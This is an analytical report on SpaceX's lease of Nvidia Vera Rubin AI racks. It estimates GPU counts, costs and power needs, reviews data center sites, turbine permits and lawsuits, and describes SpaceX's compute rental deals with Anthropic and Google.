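Musk's forecast for 2027 deserves much less confidence, and he raised it between the calls. In August he expected the total at the end of 2027 to be closer to 10 gigawatts than to 5, and in October he said he would be surprised if it were less than 13. SpaceX added 0.3 gigawatts in the third quarter. To add 10 in a year, it would have to average 2.5 a quarter, more than eight times as much.

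Musk's revenue forecasts have grown even faster. The Next Web's *Elon Musk said SpaceX will hit $1trn in revenue by 2030* reported that in August he expected $1 trillion of revenue in 2030, though the shares fell by as much as 11% after the results. By October he thought SpaceX's annualized revenue might reach $500 billion to $1 trillion by the end of 2027. Its third-quarter revenue was equivalent to about $58 billion a year.

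Missing the 2027 target would affect how SpaceX uses the chips as well as how many it has. If it added 5 gigawatts instead of 10 and ended the year with 8, a 1.3-gigawatt training cluster would take up about 16% of its computing rather than 10%. SpaceX would have to accept that larger share, shrink the cluster or finish it later.

Outsiders can't check the forecasts about use in the same way, because SpaceX publishes its total capacity but not how much of it goes to Grok or to customers. SpaceX also warned at the start of each call that actual results could differ from its executives' expectations, so it has not committed to the 10%, the training cluster or a large role for Grok Bot.

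## How much computing power the money buys

At the full $51.3 billion, the lease probably covers about 365,000 Vera Rubin GPUs in roughly 5,000 racks. Running them would take about 1.4 gigawatts of electricity, including cooling. SpaceX has not published a count, so these figures come from estimates of what a rack costs and how much power it uses. The number of GPUs could reasonably be from 310,000 to 450,000.

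### What is in a Vera Rubin rack

Nvidia lists 72 Rubin GPUs and 36 Vera CPUs, the ordinary processors that run the surrounding software, in its main Vera Rubin rack, the NVL72. Each GPU has 288 gigabytes of fast memory (HBM4), for a total of 20.7 terabytes per rack. Together, the CPUs have up to 54 terabytes of slower memory.

A rack calculates faster when it uses less precise numbers. With 8-bit numbers, which are common in AI, it can do 1,260 petaflops, or 1.26 million trillion calculations a second. With 4-bit numbers it reaches 2,520 petaflops in training and 3,600 in inference, although the inference figure includes the speedup from a shortcut that skips some of the zeros. With 16-bit numbers it reaches 288 petaflops.

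Water or another liquid cools the whole rack and can enter at up to 45°C. Hashrate Index says most climates are cool enough to supply water at that temperature without chillers, which saves electricity. It puts the rack's power draw at about 190 kilowatts in an efficient mode and 230 kilowatts at full performance.

Nvidia's own figure is lower, at 2.5 kilowatts per GPU or 180 kilowatts per rack, based on fitting 40,000 GPUs into a 100-megawatt site. That site uses Nvidia's power-saving design, which SpaceX may not use in its halls.

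*SpaceX leva 20 mil racks da Nvidia Vera Rubin* (Rockweew, 2026) reports that Nvidia also reduced some specifications in September 2026. At the launch, Tom's Hardware gave each GPU's memory speed as 22 terabytes a second, but Nvidia now lists 19.2. The cut affects inference more than training, because a GPU producing text spends much of its time reading the model's parameters from memory.

GPU counts can be off by a factor of two because each Rubin GPU package contains two large processing chips. Nvidia at first counted those chips separately and called the rack NVL144, the name used in Tom's Hardware's *Nvidia's Vera Rubin platform in depth*. It now counts each package as one GPU, the method used for the estimates below.

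SpaceX seems to count packages too. According to Epoch AI's *Colossus 2* (2026), a profile of the Memphis site by a research group that tracks large data centers, SpaceX's prospectus gives about 210 megawatts for 110,000 GB200 processors. That is 1.9 kilowatts per processor, about what a whole package and its share of the rack would use.

### What a rack costs

Morgan Stanley estimated in the spring of 2026 that large cloud companies would pay about $7.8 million per rack, including $55,000 for each GPU, according to Tom's Hardware. The bank put the previous generation's GB300 rack at about $4 million.

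In June, Bernstein estimated that a Vera Rubin rack would cost $9.1 million. It argued that the lower figure relied on old memory prices, according to Zafar's *Bernstein Warns NVIDIA’s Vera Rubin Racks Will Hit $9.1 Million*. Bernstein expects HBM4 to cost about $53 per gigabyte in 2027, up from $16.60, and thinks Nvidia will pass the increase on to its customers.

*英伟达数据中心成本大涨，这笔账对科技巨头还划算吗?*, a Chinese account of the report by 卜, puts the cost of the 72 GPUs at $3.96 million, memory and storage at about $3.2 million, and networking at about $1.27 million. The CPUs, cooling and power supply together add roughly half a million dollars.

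Bernstein's figure suits the lease better because the equipment arrives in 2027, but that figure may be somewhat high. Bernstein uses the same $55,000 per GPU as Morgan Stanley and adds $1.09 million for HBM4. Nvidia sells its GPUs with that memory already in the package, so Bernstein may have counted some of the memory's cost twice.

There is also evidence that the analysts' prices are too low. The investment firm Wing reviewed purchase orders for GB300 racks in August, and its *How Much Does an NVIDIA NVL72 Cost?* puts the hardware at about $5 million, a quarter more than Morgan Stanley's figure. If the $7.8 million estimate for a rack is too low by the same proportion, the actual price would be almost $10 million.

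Young Liu, the chairman of Foxconn, which assembles the racks, also gave a figure of $9.1 million in Wccftech's *Foxconn Pegs NVIDIA Vera Rubin AI Datacenter at $47 Billion Per Gigawatt*. He was probably repeating Bernstein's estimate, because he also gave the bank's figure of 3,557 racks per gigawatt.

Morgan Stanley also put the price at about $6.7 million for customers that buy memory modules themselves, according to Wallstreetcn's *NVIDIA Vera Rubin Rack Priced at $7.8 Million, Double That of Blackwell* (2026). That figure excludes the memory, so it understates the cost of a complete rack.

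### Three estimates for each budget

The calculation has three steps:

- Racks = equipment budget × (1 − share for networking and other gear) ÷ price per rack
- GPUs = racks × 72
- Site power = racks × power per rack × allowance for cooling and losses

The share of the money that goes to other equipment is the least documented input to the estimate. Wing mentions "several hundred thousand dollars" of network connections for a $5 million rack, which suggests 5% to 10%. SpaceX's "related equipment" could also include storage or racks of CPUs, so the low estimate assumes 15%.

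Epoch AI's *Largest AI data centers ranked by power capacity, 2026* (2026) uses a factor of about 1.2 for the biggest cloud companies and 1.4 for other operators to account for cooling and losses. Bernstein estimates that racks use 78% of a site's electricity, equivalent to a factor of 1.28, and rates the rack itself at 220 kilowatts.

| Input | Low | Middle | High |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Price per rack | $10 million | $9.1 million | $7.8 million |
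| Networking and other gear | 15% | 10% | 5% |
| Power per rack | 190 kW | 220 kW | 230 kW |
| Allowance for cooling and losses | 1.2 | 1.28 | 1.4 |

With $40 billion, the size of the deal in October, SpaceX would get:

| Step | Low | Middle | High |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Money left for racks | $34.0 billion | $36.0 billion | $38.0 billion |
| Racks | 3,400 | 3,956 | 4,872 |
| GPUs | 245,000 | 285,000 | 351,000 |
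| Power of the racks | 646 MW | 870 MW | 1,121 MW |
| Site power | 775 MW | 1,114 MW | 1,569 MW |

With the $51.3 billion ceiling in the signed lease:

| Step | Low | Middle | High |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Money left for racks | $43.6 billion | $46.2 billion | $48.7 billion |
| Racks | 4,361 | 5,074 | 6,248 |
| GPUs | 314,000 | 365,000 | 450,000 |
| Power of the racks | 829 MW | 1,116 MW | 1,437 MW |
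| Site power | 994 MW | 1,429 MW | 2,012 MW |

The number of GPUs depends most on the price of a rack. Raising that price from $7.8 million to $10 million, with everything else unchanged, cuts the number of GPUs by 22%. Raising the share of money spent on other gear from 5% to 15% cuts it by about 11%. The site's total power use depends almost as much on each rack's power draw as on its price, since a draw of 230 kilowatts instead of 190 increases the total by 21%.

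All of this assumes standard NVL72 racks. SpaceX is developing its own version, called Kessel, according to a headline listed on ServerNews' *Apollo и Goldman Sachs возглавили сделку по финансированию закупки ускорителей* (2026). If the leased pods use that design, the price and power could differ.

In the middle case, the lease would not fill the training cluster Musk wants to finish by mid-2027. The cluster's 440,000 Vera Rubin units would need about 6,100 racks. Even if SpaceX devoted every leased pod to the cluster, it would still need about 1,000 more racks. If it plans to use only a small share of its computing for training, most of the cluster may have to come from another purchase.

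### How the estimates compare with others

When the talks became public, *SpaceX reportedly seeking $40 billion debt package for Nvidia AI hardware* (Shilov, 2026) estimated that $40 billion could buy roughly 360,000 GPUs in 5,000 racks. That is $8 million per rack with nothing left for other equipment, so the estimate is close to the high case. At the 2027 memory prices Bernstein expects, $40 billion would more likely buy 285,000 GPUs.

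Estimates of the cost per gigawatt provide another check on the middle case. In 2025 Nvidia put the cost of a gigawatt of AI data center at $50 billion to $60 billion, well above Bernstein's estimate of $35 billion at the time, according to Investing.com's *How much does a GW of data center capacity actually cost* (2025). Bernstein now estimates $47.3 billion for Vera Rubin, including about $15 billion for land, buildings, and electrical and mechanical equipment. Subtracting that $15 billion from Nvidia's range leaves $35 billion to $45 billion for the computers. At those prices, $51.3 billion would equip 1.1 to 1.5 gigawatts, close to the middle case.

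Epoch AI puts the cost lower, at $30 billion of computer hardware per gigawatt of server power. At that price, the lease would cover 1.7 gigawatts before cooling, compared with 1.1 in the middle case. Most of the difference comes from the chip generation. A GB300 rack at $4 million and 140 kilowatts costs about $29 billion per gigawatt, while a Vera Rubin rack at $9.1 million and 220 kilowatts costs about $41 billion. SpaceX gets fewer watts for its money than it would with older chips, but much more computing per watt.

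The buildings and power equipment for 1.4 gigawatts would cost another $21 billion or so at Bernstein's rate, and the lease does not appear to cover them. Bernstein calculates that electricity for a gigawatt costs $1.3 billion a year at a fairly high price of 15 cents per kilowatt-hour. Electricity for the leased chips would therefore cost at most about $1.9 billion a year, compared with $12 billion or so a year for the equipment itself, so turning off unused pods would save little.

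### The lease as part of SpaceX's orders for 2027

The lease would cover about a quarter of the Vera Rubin racks SpaceX may receive in 2027. Jeff Pu, an analyst at GF Securities, estimated in late October that Nvidia had allotted SpaceX 20,000 of the 96,000 racks it would ship that year, according to Rockweew. SpaceX had asked for 30,000, but the smaller allotment would still make it the largest single buyer.

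If Pu is right, Musk's target of adding 10 gigawatts in 2027 looks out of reach. At 220 kilowatts each, 20,000 racks would draw 4.4 gigawatts, or 5.6 with cooling and losses. Even the 30,000 racks SpaceX wanted would draw only 6.6 gigawatts before cooling. SpaceX could make up part of the difference with older GB300 chips, but it has said it will install mainly Vera Rubin.

The estimate in The Decoder's *SpaceX’s ambitious compute goals could require over two million Nvidia Rubin GPUs* dates from August, before Musk raised his target for the end of 2027. Pu's allocation amounts to 1.44 million GPUs, well short of two million.

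### Compared with SpaceX's current chips and its rivals

Epoch AI compares data centers by converting their chips into "H100-equivalents", based on the 8-bit speed of the H100, an Nvidia GPU from 2022. A Rubin GPU has the computing power of about 8.8 H100s, so 365,000 of them would equal 3.2 million H100s. Epoch bases its figures for existing sites on satellite images, cooling equipment and company disclosures. It expects its power estimates to be within a factor of 1.4 of the true value about 80% of the time.

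| | H100-equivalents | Power of the computers | Cost |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Leased chips, middle case | 3.2 million | 1.1 GW | $51.3 billion, equipment only |
| Colossus 2 (SpaceX) | 1.11 million | 0.95 GW | $35.8 billion |
| Stargate Abilene (OpenAI) | 1.02 million | 0.82 GW | $31.2 billion |
| New Carlisle (Anthropic and Amazon) | 0.82 million | 1.04 GW | $39.3 billion |

The leased chips would have almost three times the computing power of Colossus 2 while using only slightly more electricity. The largest site in Epoch AI's records for September 2024 was the first Colossus, at 100,000 H100-equivalents. The figures for Abilene and New Carlisle are from Epoch AI's *AI data centers updates* (2026) and describe late October and early November. The costs of the three sites include buildings.

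SpaceX's total computing power is growing too fast for Colossus 2 to be a good measure of it. Based on SpaceX's listing documents, The Decoder counts about 540,000 GPUs installed or planned at the Colossus sites, equivalent to about 1.2 million H100s. The 0.3 gigawatts that SpaceX added in the third quarter could add the equivalent of another 400,000. If SpaceX then installed 200,000 GB300 chips a month for two or three months, as planned, it would end 2026 with the equivalent of about 2.6 million to 3.1 million H100s. The lease would then roughly double SpaceX's computing power.

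OpenAI and Anthropic also have far more capacity planned than these single sites. OpenAI has announced at least 10 gigawatts of Nvidia capacity, and Anthropic has announced up to 5 gigawatts at Amazon and about 3.5 gigawatts of Google's chips. The lease would be a large purchase for any of these companies, but SpaceX would not be alone in buying at this scale.

### What the chips could do

Nvidia's example of a large training run uses a model with 10 trillion parameters and 100 trillion tokens, the words and pieces of words that a model reads. It is a "mixture-of-experts" model, which uses only some of its parameters for each token. Nvidia doesn't give the share, but 10%, or 1 trillion parameters, is a reasonable assumption.

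A standard rule of thumb is that training takes six calculations per active parameter per token:

- Calculations needed: 6 × 1 trillion × 100 trillion = 6 × 10²⁶
- Speed of 365,000 GPUs at 30% of their maximum 8-bit speed: 365,000 × 17.5 × 10¹⁵ × 0.3 = 1.9 × 10²¹ a second
- Time: about 313,000 seconds, or 3.6 days

The 30% allows for time GPUs spend waiting for data and for each other. It could be lower with so many GPUs in one run, especially if they were at several sites. On Colossus 2, the same run would take about ten and a half days. If the model used all its parameters for every token, the run would take 36 days on the leased chips.

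A tenth of the leased chips could also do the mixture-of-experts run in 36 days. SpaceX could therefore train a very large Grok model on a small part of the equipment, which makes Musk's figure of 10% for training more believable. However, developing a model involves more than the final run. Developers also run many experiments and improve finished models by having them attempt huge numbers of problems. SpaceX could easily use the rest of the chips for this work if it wanted to.

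The racks are also well suited to inference. A model with 10 trillion parameters takes up about 10 terabytes at 8 bits per parameter, so one rack can hold a full copy and still have half its fast memory free for users' requests. In the middle case, SpaceX could run about 5,000 copies and divide them among many customers and sites.

Early tests suggest that the new generation improves inference more than training. *Vera Rubin NVL72 vs GB200 NVL72* (Ibarra, Shan and Nishball, 2026) tested engineering samples running DeepSeek R1 and found 5.4 times the performance per megawatt and 5 times the performance per dollar of a GB200 rack. Nvidia claims up to 10 times the performance per megawatt, but for a different model and under conditions that favor its new rack.

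Nvidia says that training a model takes a quarter as many Vera Rubin GPUs as GB200 GPUs. Each Vera Rubin GPU uses about 60% more power, so SpaceX would get only about 2.5 times as much training per megawatt. It could therefore get more out of its electricity by using the new racks mostly for inference and leaving more of the training to its Blackwell chips. Musk still plans to build a Vera Rubin training cluster, perhaps because finishing a new Grok model sooner matters more to him than saving electricity.

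## Where the chips could be installed

The leased chips will most likely go to Colossus 2, a campus on the border between Memphis and Southaven, Mississippi, where SpaceX is finishing new halls shortly before the first deliveries. This is an inference from permits, satellite images and construction dates, because SpaceX has committed only to using data centers that it selects. Colossus 2 will probably not have enough electricity for the whole order by mid-2027, so some of the chips may go to a new site at Starbase, Texas. An even larger site planned in Arizona will almost certainly not be ready in time.

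### The candidate sites

Except at Starbase and in Arizona, the power figures in the table cover only the computers. Cooling and losses add roughly 20% to 40%.

| Site | Chips installed | Power now and planned | Source of electricity | Stage and expected date |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Colossus 1, Memphis | about 230,000 | about 0.34 GW | City utility, gas turbines | Running |
| Colossus 2, Memphis | at least 440,000 | 1.25 GW now, 1.53 GW planned | Gas turbines in Southaven, some grid power, batteries | Running; third building due February 2027 |
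| Gun Range and Spam, Southaven | unknown | unknown | Presumably shared with Colossus 2 | Musk's dates: end of November and December 2026 |
| Stateline Road warehouse, Southaven | unknown | unknown | Presumably shared with Colossus 2 | Bought December 2025; present state unclear |
| Starbase, Texas | none known | 0.75 GW of turbines permitted | Gas turbines, later fuel cells | Under construction; no opening date |
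| Cochise County, Arizona | none | 6 GW planned | Grid, from a larger coal and gas plant | County vote on 9 December 2026 |

Subtracting Colossus 2 from the whole Memphis complex gives an estimate of about 344 megawatts and 230,000 chips for Colossus 1. Heffernan (2026), in *Musk and Colossus*, used Epoch AI's data to put the complex at 1.29 gigawatts and 670,000 chips in September. At that time, Epoch AI put Colossus 2 at 946 megawatts, which it matched to 440,000 chips in SpaceX's prospectus. The Decoder's lower count of 540,000 GPUs for both sites would leave only about 100,000 at Colossus 1. SpaceX is expanding elsewhere, so it would probably have to remove older racks from Colossus 1 to fit leased ones.

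Colossus 2 grew from 239 megawatts in October 2025 to 490 in April 2026 and 946 in June. On 6 November, Epoch AI still ranked the site second in the world based on the June figure. Epoch AI has since raised its estimate to 1,246 megawatts, the most of any known AI data center. Colossus 1 brings the total to about 1.6 gigawatts, close to the 1.7 gigawatts SpaceX reported for the end of September.

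In August, Epoch AI expected SpaceX to complete Building 3 in late February 2027 and bring the campus to 1,531 megawatts. The public did not yet know about Gun Range and Spam, two more halls just south of the state line. SpaceXAI, as xAI is now called, had not announced Spam when Harress (2026) asked about it for *Two more SpaceXAI data centers planned for Southaven*. The company, eight Southaven officials and the state's environmental regulator gave no answers. Musk then wrote on X that Gun Range was on course to be operating by the end of November and Spam in December. It is unclear whether Gun Range started on time.

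Musk's dates for this campus have been much too early before. On 17 January he announced that Colossus 2 was operational as the world's first gigawatt training cluster and would reach 1.5 gigawatts in April. Satellite images suggested that the site had only 350 megawatts of cooling, according to 3DTested's *Elon Musk's xAI Colossus 2 is nowhere near 1 gigawatt capacity*. Epoch AI estimates that Colossus 2 came close to a gigawatt in June and will reach 1.5 gigawatts about ten months after Musk's date.

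MZX Tech, a SpaceX affiliate, owns much of the land. According to *The Factory That Changed Everything*, a newsletter article based on property and permit records, the company acquired a former Duke Energy site in Southaven in July 2025 for a recorded price of $10, and an 810,000-square-foot warehouse on Stateline Road that December. The Mississippi Governor's Office announced a $20 billion data center in Southaven, presumably in this warehouse, with a planned start in February 2026. Epoch AI may already count it as part of Colossus 2.

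SpaceX announced the Texas and Arizona projects on 12 November. *Elon Musk's SpaceX is betting $74 billion on AI data centers* (Occhino, 2026) puts the cost at more than $24 billion for Starbase and roughly $50 billion for Cochise County. The Starbase project covers 444 acres near the Port of Brownsville. Work there had begun before the announcement, and *Elon Is Doing It Again* (Knuhtsen, Eliahou Ontiveros and Patel, 2026) includes an image of the site from 29 October.

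SpaceX wants to use at least some of the computing at Starbase to train an AI model for Starmind, its planned satellite network, according to EconoTimes' *SpaceX Permit Details Planned 4.3-Gigawatt Bloom Energy Fuel-Cell Installation in Texas* (2026). Leased chips at Starbase could therefore support the orbital program from the ground. But 4.3 gigawatts of fuel cells could run about three times as many chips as the lease covers. One model should need far less than that, so SpaceX would have plenty of capacity for other work.

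The Arizona site is at a much earlier stage. It would take power from the grid, and SpaceX says the nearby Apache Generating Station would grow from about 1 gigawatt to more than 6. The permit application also lists $3.6 billion of grid upgrades. Even if the county approves the project on 9 December, SpaceX is very unlikely to finish enough of this work by June.

SpaceX may also build a data center at Terafab, its planned chip factory in Grimes County, Texas. Knuhtsen and colleagues think so, partly because of a conversation between SpaceX representatives and county officials. SpaceX could also rent data center space, but so far it has mostly bought land and built its own data centers, so renting is probably a fallback.

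### How much space SpaceX will have

On 3 November, Knuhtsen and colleagues counted 3.6 gigawatts of SpaceX data centers under construction. Based on SpaceX's forecasts, the GB300 chips it is still installing in 2026 should use 0.3 to 1 gigawatt of this capacity, which would leave 2.6 to 3.3 gigawatts for 2027. The leased chips need about 1.1 gigawatts, not counting cooling, so by these estimates they would fit easily.

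But they will have to share the space with SpaceX's other purchases. If Nvidia delivers half of the 20,000 racks in Jeff Pu's estimate by the end of June, they will need 2.2 gigawatts, and there will still be room. If SpaceX instead installs 200,000 Vera Rubin chips a month, as it has said it will, it will need about 3.7 gigawatts by the end of June and run out of room.

SpaceX builds fast enough to have most of these halls ready in time. According to Knuhtsen and colleagues, a hall at Colossus 2 called MiniHard took about five months to build, and Gun Range should take about four. Their firm, SemiAnalysis, sells data on these projects and is unusually confident about SpaceX's targets. But Epoch AI's separate satellite record also shows the campus gaining about 700 megawatts in the eight months to June.

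Electricity is the harder problem. This is what Colossus 2 can draw on:

| Source | Capacity | Position in early December 2026 |
| --- | --- | --- |
| 41 permanent gas turbines, Southaven | 1,200 MW | Permit in force; unclear how many are running |
| Memphis utility | under 160 MW | Running; shared with Colossus 1 |
| Tennessee Valley Authority | over 100 MW approved; "almost a gigawatt" according to Musk | Connection under construction |
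| 69 temporary gas turbines, Southaven | unknown | SpaceX has agreed to remove them |
| Batteries | 5.9 gigawatt-hours of storage | Installation under way |

The Tennessee Valley Authority (TVA) is the federal company that supplies power to the region. Musk posted on 29 November that SpaceX was connecting Colossus 2 to TVA's grid at 500 kilovolts. Voltgrid News' *SpaceX Colossus 2* (2026) found no confirmation from TVA of either the connection or its size. In August, TVA's board approved a load of more than 100 megawatts for MZX Tech without giving an upper limit. SpaceX has to build the transmission lines and transformers itself, and it has not published a schedule.

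Without the larger TVA connection, the permanent turbines and the grid supply about 1,460 megawatts. The computers already at Colossus 2 need about 1,500, even with the lowest allowance for cooling. Once the temporary turbines were gone, SpaceX would have no electricity left for the leased chips.

If Musk's figure is right, the total supply rises to about 2,300 megawatts, and SpaceX has 700 to 800 megawatts to spare. The leased chips need about 1,430 megawatts including cooling, so that surplus could power about half of them. Even this estimate is generous, because it assumes that all 41 turbines run at full output with none in reserve and that Colossus 1 takes nothing from the city utility. The last GB300 chips of 2026 will also use some of the surplus.

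The batteries do not add to this supply. They could run the current computers for less than five hours, and SpaceX presumably wants them mainly to smooth out sudden changes in demand.

The 750 megawatts of turbines at Starbase could power another half of the leased chips. SpaceX could just about power the whole order across both sites if it finished the TVA connection and the Texas plant in time and gave these chips priority. Knuhtsen and colleagues find a similar gap across the company, with more than 9 gigawatts of data centers on the way and a little over 8 gigawatts of power. They note that SpaceX often finds power for a site after construction has started.

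Colossus 2 is still the best guess for the first batches. It has working halls and staff and should get at least some spare power, and no other SpaceX site is close to being able to hold the training cluster Musk wants by the end of June. It is harder to guess where the later batches will go.

### The turbines in Southaven

SpaceX got Colossus 2 running quickly with truck-mounted gas turbines across the state line in Southaven. It argues that these count as mobile equipment, which can run for up to a year without the air permit that a fixed power plant needs. According to Particle.news' *SpaceX Discloses $2.8 Billion Gas‑Turbine Buy*, the Environmental Protection Agency concluded earlier in 2026 that xAI had operated turbines in violation of federal clean-air law.

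The NAACP sued over the turbines in April together with two environmental law groups, Earthjustice and the Southern Environmental Law Center. They called the site a "personal power plant" and believed it had 33 turbines. The state regulator then confirmed 46, and Cleanview, a firm that tracks energy projects, counted 59 in satellite images from mid-May. That month the NAACP asked the court for an emergency order to shut the turbines down. xAI replied that its data centers "cannot currently function" without them. The company had an interest in saying so, but the statement is believable because its data centers get little power from the grid.

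On 31 July, SpaceX and the state regulator announced that the company would remove all the temporary turbines, which by then numbered 69 (Nguyen, 2026, *SpaceXAI to remove 69 temporary turbines at Southaven facility by 2027*). This meets one of the campaigners' main demands, but SpaceX will lose the power they supply at about the time the first leased chips arrive.

In early November a federal court refused to dismiss the lawsuit and confirmed that the NAACP has the right to sue (Ireland, 2026, *Mississippi Court Rejects SpaceX’s Bid to Toss Out Southaven Turbines Lawsuit*). The court has not yet decided whether SpaceX broke the law. A shutdown order would do the most damage if it came before SpaceX had replaced the temporary turbines. After that, the case would matter less for the leased chips.

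SpaceX has had more success with its permanent plant. Mississippi's permit board unanimously approved the 41 turbines in March and upheld the permit at a hearing on 9 and 10 November, according to *Mississippi Permit Board Affirms Past Ruling Allowing SpaceX’s Turbines in Southaven* (Ireland, 2026). SpaceX can keep building the plant unless a court intervenes.

SpaceX also has to obtain the turbines. Those covered by the Southaven permit average about 29 megawatts each, so powering the leased chips would take about 49 of that size. In its prospectus, SpaceX disclosed plans to buy about $2.8 billion of turbines over three years, including a pending $2 billion deal for mobile units. It is also moving mobile turbines between sites, according to Knuhtsen and colleagues, so some of the Southaven turbines could go to Starbase.

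### Permits in Texas

SpaceX needed a state air permit for its Starbase power plant, but in September Governor Greg Abbott paused all such permits for data centers. The regulator started issuing them again in mid-November and approved SpaceX's on 16 November. The permit allows 35 mobile turbines, to be replaced later by eight larger permanent ones. *Texas Just Started Approving Data Center Permits Again* (Thomas, 2026) reports, based on satellite images, that SpaceX began installing the mobile turbines before it had the permit.

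Abbott had just lost his re-election campaign, and the advocacy group Public Citizen objected to the timing. Its *Lame-Duck Data Center Rush* (2026) accused the regulator of restarting without telling the public. Governor-elect Gina Hinojosa, who takes office in January, has promised to freeze data center approvals until lawmakers pass new protections. SpaceX already has its permit for the turbines, so a freeze would threaten later expansion at Starbase more than the first 750 megawatts.

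Local politics has cost SpaceX money so far but has apparently caused little delay. On 17 November, Cameron County's commissioners voted 3–2 against pursuing talks on a ten-year property tax exemption. Starbase, a small city that grew up around the launch site, will consider its own tax break on 9 December. Brownsville's 90-day moratorium on data centers does not apply to the land, because Brownsville released it at SpaceX's request and Starbase then annexed it.

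### Water, cooling and the neighbors

Mississippi alleges that SpaceX started building its Southaven data centers without the permits that state water pollution law requires. The company told investors that penalties could reach $6.1 million, according to Daily Press' *SpaceXAI started Southaven data center construction without water permits, Mississippi alleges* (2026). That is less than one Vera Rubin rack is likely to cost, and equals about four hours of rent at the lease's full rate. A fine of this size gives SpaceX almost no reason to slow down, though an order to stop work could delay construction.

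Water for cooling looks like a smaller obstacle. Colossus 2 relies on air-cooled condensers and chillers, which suit the warm-water cooling of Vera Rubin racks. Epoch AI expects the campus to have about 1,390 megawatts of permanent cooling in February, about 140 megawatts less than the power of its computers. SpaceX could cover the difference with mobile coolers. Gun Range and Spam will need their own cooling.

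Residents of Southaven worry about air pollution, noise, electricity prices and whether they will have a real say before SpaceX builds more. *The data center backlash comes for SpaceXAI's Colossus* (Gaffney, 2026) traces much of the anger to the temporary turbines. SpaceX is trying to buy hundreds of nearby homes, which would reduce noise complaints and house its construction workers. The purchases do little for residents who stay, though they may help those who want to leave.

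The South Texas Environmental Justice Network makes similar objections at Starbase. It expects the project to pollute the air, use up water and raise energy bills. SpaceX replies that the site will generate its own electricity and take none from the public grid. That partly addresses the concern about bills, but the site's turbines may still emit up to 248 tons of nitrogen oxides a year. Other residents support the project because they want the jobs.

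In Arizona, SpaceX has promised lower electricity bills, a 20% cut in property taxes and about 1,000 permanent jobs. Occhino reports that residents and officials want proof first, and the state's attorney general has asked the county to delay its vote. In the November elections, opponents of data centers won 37 of the 38 local ballot contests with complete counts. None of this is likely to keep leased chips out of Memphis in early 2027, but it could limit where SpaceX installs later ones.

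### What SpaceX could do if the halls are late

Since the rent starts on delivery, SpaceX would want to delay any batch it could not yet power. It could ask Nvidia and the lessor to deliver later, though it is not public whether the contracts allow this. But SpaceX would be reluctant to give up its place in the queue when Nvidia's other customers want the same racks.

If electricity is short, a better option might be to switch off some older chips and power the leased Vera Rubin racks first, because they do more computing with the same amount of electricity. However, SpaceX's agreements with customers may limit which chips it can turn off.

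Delays in finishing data halls could also change what SpaceX uses the new chips for first. It could install each batch wherever it had power, even if that meant a few hundred racks in one building and a few hundred in another state. That would suit inference, but it would make Musk's training cluster harder to finish on time.

SpaceX would be paying rent, so it would have good reason to run whatever work could start first. Musk might still reserve the best halls for the cluster and delay inference and customers' work. He would have less need to choose between them if SpaceX finished the TVA connection early in the year.

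## Renting computing power to other companies

SpaceX probably plans to rent out much of its new computing power, since rentals already bring in most of its AI revenue. At the full contract rates due from December 2026, Anthropic and Google would together pay about $48 billion a year, four times the average yearly cost of the lease. But SpaceX should be able to serve both with chips it installs before the leased ones arrive, and no customer is known to have a contract for the new equipment.

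### Where the AI revenue comes from

The Super Intelligence segment's revenue was $7.56 billion in the third quarter of 2026, up from $813 million a year earlier. SpaceX attributes the growth mainly to its cloud services agreements and to Cursor and Grok, but its two revenue lines do not separate the three.

The best clue to the split is SpaceX's largest customer, "Customer B", which buys computing power and provided 34.5% of the whole company's revenue in the third quarter. Cape Fear Advisors (2026) calculates in *Anthropic and SpaceX* that this was about $5.03 billion. American companies must disclose when one customer provides at least 10% of their revenue, but they don't have to name it.

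Customer B is almost certainly Anthropic. Bloomberg reported this on 29 October, citing a person familiar with the matter, according to *Anthropic is SpaceX's biggest customer, bringing in a third of revenue* (Stanciuc, 2026). Customer B's average payment of $1.68 billion a month also fits, because it is between the price Anthropic agreed to in June and the higher price it expects to pay from December.

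| | Second quarter 2026 | Third quarter 2026 |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Super Intelligence revenue | $2.56 billion | $7.56 billion |
| From Customer B | $1.5 billion | $5.0 billion |
| From everyone else | $1.0 billion | $2.5 billion |
| Operating result | loss of $1.26 billion | profit of $0.43 billion |

The second-quarter figure for Customer B is based on The Next Web's report that the customer provided 19.5% of company revenue. In the third quarter, Customer B provided two-thirds of the segment's revenue and 70% of its revenue increase from the second quarter.

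Rental's true share is somewhat higher, because the $2.5 billion from everyone else includes any smaller rental customers. It also includes Grok, Cursor and advertising. Advertising brought in $1.84 billion in 2025, so it probably brings in only about half a billion dollars a quarter.

The segment's operating income was $431 million, or about 6% of its revenue. Rental alone is probably much more profitable, because the segment's costs also include training Grok. SpaceX does not publish a separate profit figure for rental.

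### The contracts with Anthropic and Google

Anthropic first rented all of Colossus 1, which has over 220,000 GPUs, in May. It wanted to meet surging demand for Claude and raise its customers' usage limits, according to Bloomberg's *Anthropic Signs Computing Deal With SpaceX to Meet AI Demand* (2026). Anthropic then added capacity at Colossus 2, according to Verdict's description of a post by Tom Brown, its co-founder and chief compute officer. By June the deal covered about 325,000 GPUs.

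Anthropic disclosed in October, in the documents for its own stock market listing, that it had amended its agreements with SpaceX and could now spend up to $120.5 billion on them. In May, Bloomberg's *Anthropic to Pay SpaceX Nearly $45 Billion for Computing Deal* (2026) had reported a total of nearly $45 billion.

| | Anthropic, June terms | Anthropic, October terms | Google |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
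| GPUs | about 325,000 | unknown | about 110,000 |
| Site | Colossus 1 and 2 | Memphis | unknown |
| Monthly price at full capacity | $1.25 billion | about $3.1 billion | about $920 million |
| Full capacity from | about July 2026 | December 2026 | October 2026 |
| Ends | May 2029 | 2029 | June 2029 |
| Cancellation | 90 days' notice after the first three months | 90 days' notice after initial periods ending in January and March 2027 | probably also 90 days' notice |
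| Price per GPU-hour | $5.27 | unknown | $11.46 |

The last row shows the monthly price divided by the number of GPUs and by 730 hours. Google pays more than twice as much per GPU as Anthropic did under the June terms. Google may be getting newer chips, while about two-thirds of the GPUs in Anthropic's June deal were at Colossus 1, the older site.

The two prices also give a rough idea of how many GPUs Anthropic will have in December. Its monthly bill has risen by $1.85 billion since June. That increase would pay for another 480,000 GPUs at Anthropic's old price or 220,000 at Google's, for a total of about 550,000 to 810,000.

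Customers would then be using between half and three-quarters of SpaceX's chips. SpaceX had about 670,000 chips at its Memphis sites in September, according to Epoch AI's data, and would have about 1.27 million by the end of the year if it installed 200,000 a month, as Musk planned. Customers would have about 660,000 to 920,000 of these, including Google's GPUs. If SpaceX has fallen behind that schedule, the customers' share is higher, or Anthropic is still waiting for some of its capacity.

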